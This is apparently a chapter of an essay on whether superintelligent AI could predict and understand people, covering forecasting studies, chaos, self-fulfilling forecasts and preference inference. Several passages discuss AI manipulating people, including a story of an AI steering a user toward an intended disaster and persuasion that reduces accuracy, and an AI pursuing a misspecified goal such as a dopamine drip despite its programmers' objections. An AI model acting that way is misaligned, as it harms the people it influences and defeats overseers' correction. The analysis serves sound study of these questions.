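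AI also predicted averages well in other early tests. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of one large study of emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), GPT-4 played the participants in 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 reproduced only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. If praise makes employees work harder, that is a main effect, and if it does so only for new employees, that is an interaction. Interactions matter more for explanatory understanding, which requires knowing what would happen if conditions changed. But they are harder to replicate with human participants,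 so some of GPT-4's failures may reflect weak original findings.

The best recent test is in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). The economist Eva Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, and asked them to predict how large each effect would be. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials. She used only results that came out after each model's training data ended, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

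GPT-6 Astra could attempt 862 of these questions, from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, equivalent to 0.8 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. Guessing the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of only 0.082, because most of the effects are small. On average squared error, which penalises big misses more heavily, Astra did 39% better than this guess. After Vivalt adjusted for chance variation in the studies, where she had the data, it did 55% better.

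Astra's forecasts were also less exaggerated than GPT-4's. The line of best fit between its forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean no exaggeration on average. The models' stated ranges were fairly well calibrated, with 80% ranges containing the true result about 80% of the time.

It's hard to tell how quickly models are improving at this. On the same 21 papers, the average squared error was 0.030 for GPT-5.1, but about 0.023 for the next four models and 0.021 for Astra. Vivalt compared the models with statistical benchmarks, not economists, so the study also can't show whether they are superhuman.

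### How lives turn out

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes in children's lives at age 15, including their school grades and whether a parent had been laid off. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the data, which came from a study that interviewed more than 4,200 families six times over 15 years. The researchers submitted 160 models, ranging from simple to very complex.

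None of the predictions were very accurate. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best scores were 0.23 for whether the household had trouble affording basic needs, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs.

A follow-up from October 2026, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, makes it less likely that the organisers just chose six unpredictable outcomes. It covered hundreds of outcomes, with thousands of models trained for each, and most of those outcomes weren't very predictable either. The methods that had won the original challenge did little better than an extremely simple benchmark.

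These predictions may be poor because the models are too crude, there are too few families to learn from, or the surveys leave out things that matter, such as how a parent's employer is doing. Some of what happens to people may also be due to chance, which no data would reveal.

In a Dutch competition reported in *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some used a survey and others used official registers of the whole population. More advanced methods and data on more people did not seem to improve the predictions. Advanced models, including a language model, did no better than classical ones, and predictions from the much larger registers were no better than those from the survey.

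The best score was 0.76 with the survey and 0.59 with the registers. This score, called F1, combines the share of births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen. If both shares are 76%, the score is 0.76. The survey may have led to better predictions because it covered things that registers don't record, such as whether people wanted a child, although scores from different samples aren't strictly comparable.

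The researchers also simulated the chance involved in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that it would limit even an ideal forecaster to between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey. So this chance explains some of the errors, but not all. The rest could come from missing information or from other kinds of chance, such as whether someone meets a partner.

Better information can improve predictions a lot. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used short essays that people had written at age 11 about their hopes for the future. Language models turned the essays into numbers for a statistical model. Together with genetic data and teachers' assessments, the essays predicted cognitive ability with a score of 0.7 on the scale where 1 is perfect, and explained 38% of the differences in how far people got in education. With only ordinary survey data, the results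 were about as poor as in the Fragile Families Challenge. Ability and education may also be easier to predict than a layoff, because they depend on traits that don't change much.

Some evidence also suggests that newer models can predict people's lives better from ordinary records. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the life histories of about 65,000 Germans as text and trained a language model on them. The model was three times as good as the best older method at predicting both what would happen next in someone's life and when. It could still be wrong most of the time if the older method was poor.

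### World events

AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about world events. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters using Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. An 80% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.04 (0.2²), and a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

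In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were still ahead of AI by 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

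The claim depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with the superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says the adjustment gets less reliable over time.

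The other problem is that forecasters are given the current market price on the market questions, so they could score well by mostly copying it. Dominus (2026) calculated in a forum post that none of the 527 forecasters reliably beat that price, after allowing for the number tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more recent comparison in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the humans won. The bots scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which Metaculus couldn't distinguish from a tie. That summer they scored −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

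The bots may be catching up mainly by doing more research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks human forecasters often rely on judgment because the full analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. One agent, made by a company he works with, read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. If he is right, a system can match the best forecasters without any special insight into people. Many of the questions aren't closely about people anyway, such as one from the spring about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

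### Changing people's minds

A system that can predict how people will respond to a message can also choose the message that will influence them most. As Bickley describes, the *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose among existing ones.

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade people on 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative gains, so a 51% gain would turn a 10-point shift in opinion on a 100-point scale into a shift of about 15 points.

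Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model both made less difference. The more effective methods worked largely by getting models to include more information, but they also made the models' claims less accurate. A model can therefore change someone's mind without knowing much about them, so its persuasiveness is weak evidence that it understands individuals.

### What follows for much stronger systems

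A poor score in these tests shows only how particular models did with particular data, so a stronger system might do much better. The Dutch study is the exception because it estimated a ceiling on accuracy, but that ceiling accounts only for the chance involved in having a child. A good score doesn't show how much AI could still improve either. If AI and human forecasters are now equally accurate, a superintelligence might be far more accurate, or both might already be close to the limit of what is possible.

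People's inconsistency limits prediction less than it seems to. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a survey question 90% of the time, depending on their mood. If they take the survey twice, their answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A machine that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time, so it would predict their next answer better than their last answer does. This means relative accuracy can exceed 100%, though digital twins are nowhere near that.

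It's less clear whether more intelligence would help without more information. Newer models didn't make better twins from the same 500 answers, but that test used only models from 2025 or earlier, and none was far beyond human ability. To find out, researchers could give successive generations of AI the same records of the same people and see whether the predictions keep improving. They could also keep the model fixed and add new kinds of records, such as diaries or essays.

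None of these experiments tested a system that could choose its own questions, as a superintelligence could. They also provide little evidence about the long run. For example, all the questions in the Metaculus spring tournament were settled within about five months.

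## Limits on predicting people and societies

A superintelligence could have far better records than today's models and reason about them far better, yet still be unable to predict who will win an election in thirty years. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the state of every object, and so could predict the entire future with certainty. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no machine bound by physical law could do this, because tiny measurement errors can grow too fast.

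### Errors that keep doubling

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures something with an error of 0.1%, and the error doubles every month. After five months it is 3.2%. After ten it is 102%, as large as the thing measured, and the forecast is worthless. The prediction horizon is the time it takes to reach that point:

horizon = D × log₂(L/e)

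Here D is the doubling time, e is the starting error and L is the largest error the forecaster can accept.

Better measurement extends the horizon very slowly. In this example, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten months, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Adding ten years would take about 10³⁶ times the precision. Heninger and Johnson mention that the most precise measurement ever made, of the electron's magnetism, is accurate to nine significant digits. A forecaster who knew everything relevant about a society that precisely could predict it only about 30 months ahead.

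How far ahead a forecast stays useful depends more on how quickly errors double than on how precise the initial measurements are, but the doubling time is a property of the system that the forecaster can't change. An error of 0.1% ruins a forecast in ten months if errors double every month, and in a century if they double every ten years.

Chaos rules out forecasting the exact course of events beyond a certain point, but it usually leaves averages and frequencies predictable. In weather, the standard example, detailed simulations do worse after about ten days than a guess based on past weather in the same place, yet anyone can predict that Moscow will be colder in January than in July. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably, or a tiny difference at the start decides which of several long-run patterns the system settles into. If one chance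 event could make a country either a democracy or a dictatorship, no one could predict which from its past averages.

### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence at every scale from molecules to societies and finds both chaotic and stable behaviour at nearly all of them. The same cells can switch between the two. When experimenters flash a light at a retina fewer than 9 times a second, every flash produces the same pattern of firing. Above 9 flashes a second, the pattern repeats only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, the response is chaotic, and people say the light flickers.

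Researchers disagree about whether the normal electrical activity of the whole brain is chaotic or just noisy. During an epileptic seizure it is clearly chaotic, and uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, even a measurement accurate to one part in a billion would be useless for prediction after about 12 seconds.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. The atom-perfect simulation of Anna would therefore be impossible to build. In a slightly imperfect one, different neurons might soon fire at different times than in the real Anna's brain.

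That sounds worse than it is, because Anna can go to work on Monday whichever neurons fire on Sunday night. AI Impacts accepts that much of what people do is predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain aren't behaving chaotically or because the chaos averages out. One reader who discussed *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong argued that nobody should have expected to forecast a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, and thought that a random number generator could do anything useful that chaos does in the brain. The second claim seems compatible with RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024), which suggests that chaos may help brains to compute probabilities. If the reader is right, a simulated Anna with random numbers in place of the chaos could accept job offers about as often as the real one, even if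 she didn't make the same choice on the same day.

### Habits, traffic and wars

In a stable process, errors shrink over time. A commuter who misses her usual train takes the next one, and by lunchtime the delay makes no difference. A disturbance that starts at 10% and halves every week is down to about 0.01% after ten weeks, so a forecaster could have ignored it from the start.

Many institutions work this way. A country with a fixed election date will probably vote on that date whatever happens in the meantime. When an official resigns, someone else takes over the same duties under the same rules. Forecasters can often predict what an office will be doing in ten years without knowing who will run it.

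Traffic on a busy motorway bunches into stop-and-go waves and can become chaotic, but engineers design roads to prevent this. AI Impacts also reports some evidence of chaos in financial markets, but thinks a better explanation for why they are hard to predict is that people trade on any pattern they find in prices until it disappears.

Institutions can also magnify small events. In 1914 a driver's wrong turn gave an assassin the chance to shoot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and the great powers' alliances and mobilisation plans helped turn the killing into a world war. A bank that would survive withdrawals by ten nervous customers may fail if the queue they form outside prompts others to withdraw their money too. Kahneman and Klein, in a passage that Sotala quotes, ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It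 would surely have been very different, but they doubt that anyone could know how.

Nobody has measured a doubling time for a country's politics, so the one-month figure is only an illustration. A single society probably has many horizons, since its age structure is fairly predictable twenty years ahead but its next scandal is not.

### Missing information and computing power

Missing measurements limit forecasts, as growing errors do. For example, whether a government falls may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) treats it as an open scientific question whether any technology consistent with physics could learn enough about a brain, without destroying it, to predict its choices. By "predict" he means giving accurate probabilities, because quantum randomness rules out anything better even for a single radioactive atom.

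AI Impacts argues that a superintelligence couldn't track the thermal motion of atoms, because it could then sort fast atoms from slow ones and break the second law of thermodynamics. This conclusion seems too strong. On the usual account, tracking the atoms wouldn't break the law, because erasing the measurements uses energy. Still, tracking them would take an absurd amount of energy if the goal were only to predict how one person will vote.

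Simulating brains also takes a lot of computation. AI Impacts collects estimates for one brain that range from 10¹¹ operations a second, John von Neumann's figure from 1958, to 10⁴³ for following the random motion of its molecules. Most experts in an informal poll put the figure between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. At the bottom of that range, simulating eight billion people in real time would take 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second, or about eight trillion of today's AI chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. Simulating a year in a day would take 365 times as many chips.

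When people interact, there are too many possible futures to check every one. If twenty people each choose between two options at ten successive meetings, there are 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of choices. But a forecaster with an accurate model of the twenty people doesn't have to list them all, because 10,000 random runs of the model will usually give the probability of a particular result to within one percentage point.

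A coarser model can also predict better than a detailed one. Insurers forecast crashes without simulating drivers, and for weather more than ten days ahead, the historical average is more accurate than a simulation. AI Impacts suggests that good rules of thumb about people might likewise beat a neuron-by-neuron simulation.

Genewein and colleagues list fundamental limits that would apply to any superintelligence. The table applies the ones most relevant here to predicting people.

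| Limit | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light, or unlimited memory and computation in a finite space with finite energy | Whether predicting people takes anywhere near that much |
| Real time | Speeding up a real society to see what happens | Whether a rough simulation would be good enough |
| Observation | Perfectly precise measurement | Whether the errors grow or shrink |
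| Complexity | Fast, exact answers to the worst cases of some problems | Whether a good approximation is easy to find |
| Logic | A program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Whether the useful questions about people are of this kind |

Genewein and colleagues concede that such limits don't easily show whether a particular feat, such as simulating a full human brain, is possible. The limits do rule out complete predictive understanding, but researchers would have to study divorces to learn whether a machine could forecast them five years ahead.

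### Forecasts that people hear

People, unlike the weather, can react to a forecast. Suppose a man named Oscar always does the opposite of what anyone announces he will do. If a forecaster announces that he will drink tea, he drinks coffee, and vice versa. No announcement about his next drink can be right, yet Oscar is completely predictable. The forecaster can secretly write down "coffee" and tell him "tea", and her written prediction will be right every time.

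The philosopher Michael Scriven's *Unpredictability in Human Behavior* describes a man who reacts to a prediction without hearing what it is. A friend smirks and says he knows whether the man will marry a certain woman. The man may then care more about proving the friend wrong than about the marriage. But to do that, he has to work out what the friend expects. He might manage this with a friend, but with a superintelligence he would have to reproduce reasoning far beyond his own.

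In 1954, two papers showed that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about market prices. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out their shared idea. If P is the published forecast and R(P) is the result once people have reacted to it, the forecast is correct when R(P) = P.

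Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, because some of her supporters stay at home. If the forecast is P, her share of the vote is R(P) = 60 − 0.5(P − 50). A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because she would then get 55%, but a forecast of 56.7% would be correct, because it accounts for the supporters who stay at home in response to it.

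Simon proved, as did Grunberg and Modigliani, that such a number exists whenever R is continuous and bounded. For a vote share, you can see why on a graph of the result against the forecast, both from 0 to 100%, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve can't start below the diagonal or end above it, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Oscar's reaction jumps from one drink to the other, so it never meets the diagonal.

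A correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the candidate's supporters react only half as strongly, the right number to publish is 58%. A superintelligence could presumably estimate such reactions better than a pollster, but elections don't come often enough to give it much practice. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a correct public forecast may not even exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

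Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved the more optimistic result that a forecaster who can randomise can always efficiently find forecasts that are right on average, however abruptly people react to them. But these forecasts may be useless. In Perdomo's example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher, so no single forecast is right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average, but treats the event as a coin toss. If she announced 100% instead, the event would happen 99% of the time.

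A public forecaster can sometimes choose between forecasts that would each come true if people believed them. If everyone believes a forecast that a healthy bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if they believe a forecast that it will survive, it survives. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study this problem for an AI system whose forecasts influence the world. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the system believes after taking the forecast's own influence into account. Both bank forecasts are fixed points, and scoring the system on accuracy alone gives it no reason to prefer the one in which the bank survives.

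### Free choice and a silent predictor

Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, thought that hearing a forecast affects people in a way that leaves room for free choice. Suppose a scientist scans Anna's brain and works out that she will turn down a job. If he tells her, her brain changes, and it is no longer in the state the forecast was based on. She can believe the forecast and take the job anyway. MacKay argued that she is therefore not obliged to believe any forecast until she has made up her mind, and that until then the choice is up to her.

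*Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (2012) objects that this confuses being unpredictable with being free, which seems right. MacKay's argument also doesn't rule out predictions that a scientist keeps secret. Aaronson suggests that such a predictor could seal its forecast in an envelope for the person to open afterwards. He thinks that seeing these forecasts reliably come true would probably change someone's view of themselves as much as hearing them in advance.

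Karl Popper's best-known argument concerns history, not individual choices. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods what they will discover only later, because predicting the content of a discovery means making it already.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

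Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help here, because the forecaster lacks the knowledge either way. But the second step of Popper's argument is about a forecaster's own discoveries. A physics teacher can predict quite well what her pupils will know next year, because she already knows it. A superintelligence might similarly foresee much of what human scientists were about to find. It couldn't foresee the content of its own later discoveries, and if those shaped history more than human ones did, Popper's argument would fully apply to it. Even without knowing how, it could still predict that someone would improve batteries.

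Popper also argued in 1950 that no physical system can fully predict itself. Takács builds on this argument to claim that an omniscient predictor can't exist. That conclusion rules out complete knowledge of a world that includes the predictor, but a machine that can't fully predict itself could still predict Anna.

A superintelligence that keeps its forecasts private can still reveal them by acting on them. If it foresees a crash and quietly sells its shares, other traders see the price fall. It then has to include its own choices in what it predicts, so it faces the same problem as with a public forecast. Only a predictor that neither speaks nor acts avoids this problem completely, and few people would have a reason to build one.

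### When the society includes other superintelligences

A superintelligence has a large advantage over the people it predicts, but perhaps none over its rivals. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) describes a theorem that Seth Lloyd applied to predicting decisions. Any general method for predicting what decision-makers will decide within a given time must take longer than that time for some decisions. So no machine can predict every decision of every possible equally fast machine before that decision is made.

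Aaronson replies that a predictor needs only a little more computing power than the system it predicts. In theory, a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. Lloyd's theorem therefore matters most when the predictor and the system have similar computing power. It gives little reason to think that a superintelligence could not predict people, or that a stronger machine could not predict a weaker one.

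The stronger machine would also need to know its rival's program and data, and the rival could keep both secret or make some choices at random. If one player hides a coin in either hand and the other guesses which, a player who chooses by a fair random process loses half the time, however intelligent the opponent. People could do this too by letting a good source of random numbers choose for them. People who take advice from a superintelligence would also become harder for its rivals to predict.

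Some things about a rival would remain predictable. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. An ordinary player can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win, because the two sides are so unequal. If two equally good programs play each other, a spectator can't predict the moves or the winner. Superintelligences might also choose to be predictable, for instance by letting others inspect their code to make their agreements credible. A society of several superintelligences could be much harder to forecast than ours or, if their agreements held, somewhat easier.

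### How close people are to the limits

Neil Lawrence argued in 2016, in a passage that Sotala quotes, that limits on prediction also limit intelligence. Beyond some horizon, uncertainty swamps any forecast, and more computing power no longer helps. Sotala replies that people may be nowhere near those limits.

His best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did 100 days ahead. If chaos had been the main obstacle, tripling the horizon would have required far more precise measurements. For example, if predicting 100 days ahead required a hundredfold reduction in measurement error, predicting 300 days ahead would require a millionfold reduction. The superforecasters were part-time volunteers with no special measurements, so poor reasoning was probably the main reason the other participants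 were less accurate.

Sotala also thinks that a machine could make good forecasts after a surprising event. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the attacks of September 11, 2001, but afterward a good forecaster could have estimated how likely the United States was to threaten the Taliban and how likely the Taliban were to give up Osama bin Laden.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion made a related objection to Heninger and Johnson's essay. The essay begins with the claim that there is "ample headroom" above humans and then argues that a superintelligence wouldn't be omniscient, but the reader says both can be true. The reader imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a human, and says it would be far above us without being omniscient.

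A task can have little headroom because it is too easy, like noughts and crosses, or because it is too hard, like AI Impacts' example of pinball, where nobody can plan beyond a few bounces. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that running a company or a country is more like pinball than chess. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, and infer that intelligence helps less with long-term goals. AI Impacts finds this suggestive but points out that charm or some other skill could explain the data. It also doubts their conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because even a small advantage at a hard task is an advantage.

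### Steering without foresight

Sotala expects a superintelligence to adapt to events faster than people can instead of following one master plan. It would work like a good pinball player, who can't predict the ball's path but can keep it away from the most chaotic parts of the table and react when it comes back. Similarly, a chess program doesn't work out the whole game before its first move. It picks a strong move and recalculates after each reply.

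Correcting errors along the way can keep them from growing large. An error that starts at 1% and doubles every month passes 100% in the seventh month. If someone measures it every month and brings it back to 1%, it can stay at or below 2% for years.

Chaos prevents any machine from carrying out a plan that depends on foreseeing a long chain of events set off by one small action. AI Impacts describes a story with such a plan, in which an AI says something to its user, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, starting a long chain of events that ends in the disaster the AI intended. To steer a chaotic system, an AI would need repeated contact with it, so that it could correct errors faster than they grow. Another LessWrong reader remarked that if an AI's influence over someone depended on such corrections, time away from the AI, such as a nature retreat, might be enough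 to end it.

Steering also requires predicting only what matters for the goal. A lobbyist who wants a bill to pass needs 51 votes out of 100. She doesn't have to predict how each legislator will respond, because she can hear each answer and change her offer.

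## Knowing what people want, and acting on it

A machine might predict everything a person does without knowing what that person really wants, just as a lobbyist can win a legislator's vote without knowing what the legislator really wants. Suppose Ben takes the cake whenever someone offers him cake or fruit. He may love cake and choose what he likes, or he may hate cake and always choose what he likes least. His choices are the same either way, so a machine couldn't tell which is true by watching them, however long it watched.

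### Reading wants off behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't rule out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds. They model a person as two parts. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns those scores into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense, mistakes and biases. A planner and reward function fit the person if p(R) = π, where π is what the person does in every situation.

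They assume that the observer already knows the whole of π, so it can predict every action and has nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into π. Three of the pairs that fit Ben are:

| Ben's scores | How he chooses | How to please him |
|---|---|---|
| Cake 1, fruit −1 | Takes the highest score | Serve cake |
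| Cake −1, fruit 1 | Takes the lowest score | Serve fruit |
| Cake 0, fruit 0 | Takes cake regardless | Serve anything |

Serving Ben cake every day is ideal in the first case and as bad as possible in the second. If the machine alternates, it loses half of what it could lose in either case, and no other plan guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

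Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. But you can turn the first row of the table into the second by reversing the scores and the rule for choosing, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. The same reversal works for any person, so you can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

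For real people, simplicity also favours bad explanations. One is that Ben wants nothing and just behaves as he does. Another is that at each moment he wants to do exactly what he is doing, and succeeds perfectly. Both need little more than a description of his behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to include which of his actions are mistakes and how serious each one is, so it is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. Their results, like Legg and Hutter's intelligence score, depend on the choice of programming language, but designing a language that favours the right answer would require already knowing that answer.

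A superintelligence might study Ben's brain as well as his behaviour. That would rule out some pairs, because a brain that compares two options works differently from one that grabs cake by reflex. But it might not show whether Ben wants cake or wants to avoid it. If a circuit gives each option a number and picks cake because its number is highest, that number could be described as a benefit, or as a cost that Ben seeks out. Choosing between these descriptions requires an assumption, such as that the pleasure Ben feels counts in favour of cake.

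People routinely make such assumptions when they judge what others want and whether others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and say that nobody can deduce them from observation alone.

A machine might still learn the assumptions people use to explain each other's behaviour from remarks such as "she only took the job because she was afraid". It would first have to assume that such remarks are evidence of what people want, not just more behaviour to predict. Developers can build in that starting assumption by training the machine to agree with human judgements. But people only partly share the assumptions they use to explain behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans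 and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

### When there may be no answer

Ben presumably either likes cake or doesn't, but other preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. Suppose a woman would offer $12 for a bottle of wine after thinking of a low number and $20 after a high one. She may have a true price in mind and be biased by the number, or she may be making up a price on the spot. Even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values.

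More careful thought doesn't always help. Consider two choices, known as the Allais paradox:

- $1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. This is inconsistent under the standard theory of rational choice. The first choice is the second with an 89% chance of $1 million added to each side, so both come down to whether an 11% chance of $1 million is better than a 10% chance of $5 million. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answers were rational, people disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A machine meant to respect their preferences would have to choose between their answers from before and after the argument.

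One proposal is to act on what people would want if they were better informed. Yudkowsky's version, "coherent extrapolated volition", is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and were more like the people it wished to be. This works well when someone is missing a fact. If Anna wants a job only because she doesn't know that the company is about to close, she would stop wanting it once she found out.

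It works less well if the result depends on the order in which she learns things. Suppose Anna spends a month with people who love the city where the job is, then a month with people who left it, and ends up wanting to stay at home. If she had met the same people in the opposite order, she might have wanted to move. Both versions of Anna know the same facts and neither is obviously the real one, so a machine that chose what to tell her first would also be choosing what she would want.

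In Anna's case, full understanding could mean knowing what she would want after each way of learning, which of her wishes survive all of them, and which depend on how she learns. A superintelligence could know all of this and truthfully report that there is nothing more to know about what she wants. But if it had to act for her, it would still have to choose one version of her wishes, and understanding her better wouldn't determine which.

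### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Often what people want is clear. Nearly everyone would object if a machine told to maximise human happiness put them all on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that a machine clever enough to do this wouldn't. His reasoning is roughly:

1. A superintelligence would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are fuzzy, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short.
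2. If its programmers told it that the drip wasn't what they meant, that would be strong evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong.
3. A machine that went ahead anyway would be treating its own conclusions as beyond doubt, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
4. That contradicts what the machine knows about itself.
5. So the machine would be incoherent, and would probably notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

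Loosemore also thinks the scenario assumes an outdated kind of AI, one that uses logic to derive its actions from explicit goal statements. He expects human-level minds to satisfy many weak constraints at once, as brains do, so no single badly worded goal could override the rest. Today's neural networks are closer to this than to logic-based AI.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already answered an earlier version of the argument, in a reply known as "the genie knows but doesn't care". He agrees that a superintelligence would understand what its programmers meant, perhaps better than they did, but argues that it would act on the goals it has, which come from the much simpler system people originally built. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes his explanation of why programmers can't just instruct the early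 system to adopt better goals once it is clever enough. They would have to program that instruction too, and no "ghost in the machine" would interpret it as they intended.

Barnett also quotes a comparison from a MIRI research agenda. People have learned that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but this hasn't convinced them to stop using contraceptives. They understand the process that produced their desires without wanting what it selected for.

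Bensinger has the stronger argument. Loosemore's second step assumes that the drip is a mistake by the machine's own standards. If its goal is to do what the programmers meant, their protest is evidence that it has failed, and it has a reason to change what it is doing. If its goal is to raise dopamine levels, it learns from the protest only that the programmers disagree. A goal isn't a belief about the world, so evidence can't show that it is false. Loosemore's point about weak constraints does make a machine that fixates on a single literal instruction seem less likely. But a network that balances a thousand constraints might not include the programmers' wishes among them.

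### Do language models weaken the worry?

Earlier writers often imagined machines that took instructions too literally. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a user wishes for his elderly mother to get farther from the centre of a burning building, and a device grants the wish by throwing her out of it. Adding a button for him to press when upset doesn't help, because a burning beam flattens him before he can reach it. Yudkowsky concludes that a powerful genie is safe only if the user can tell it to do "what I should wish for".

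Language models seldom behave like this. If someone asks one how to get their mother out of a burning building, it won't suggest an explosion. Barnett takes this as evidence that one part of the problem is easier than MIRI's researchers had thought. He separates three things that a developer might want:

- an AI that understands human values,
- a usable function that tells people how good or bad an outcome is, and
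- an AI that cares about those values.

He accepts that MIRI never doubted the first and always thought the third was hard. But he thinks MIRI also described the second as hard, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, already came close to providing it, since anyone could ask the model whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

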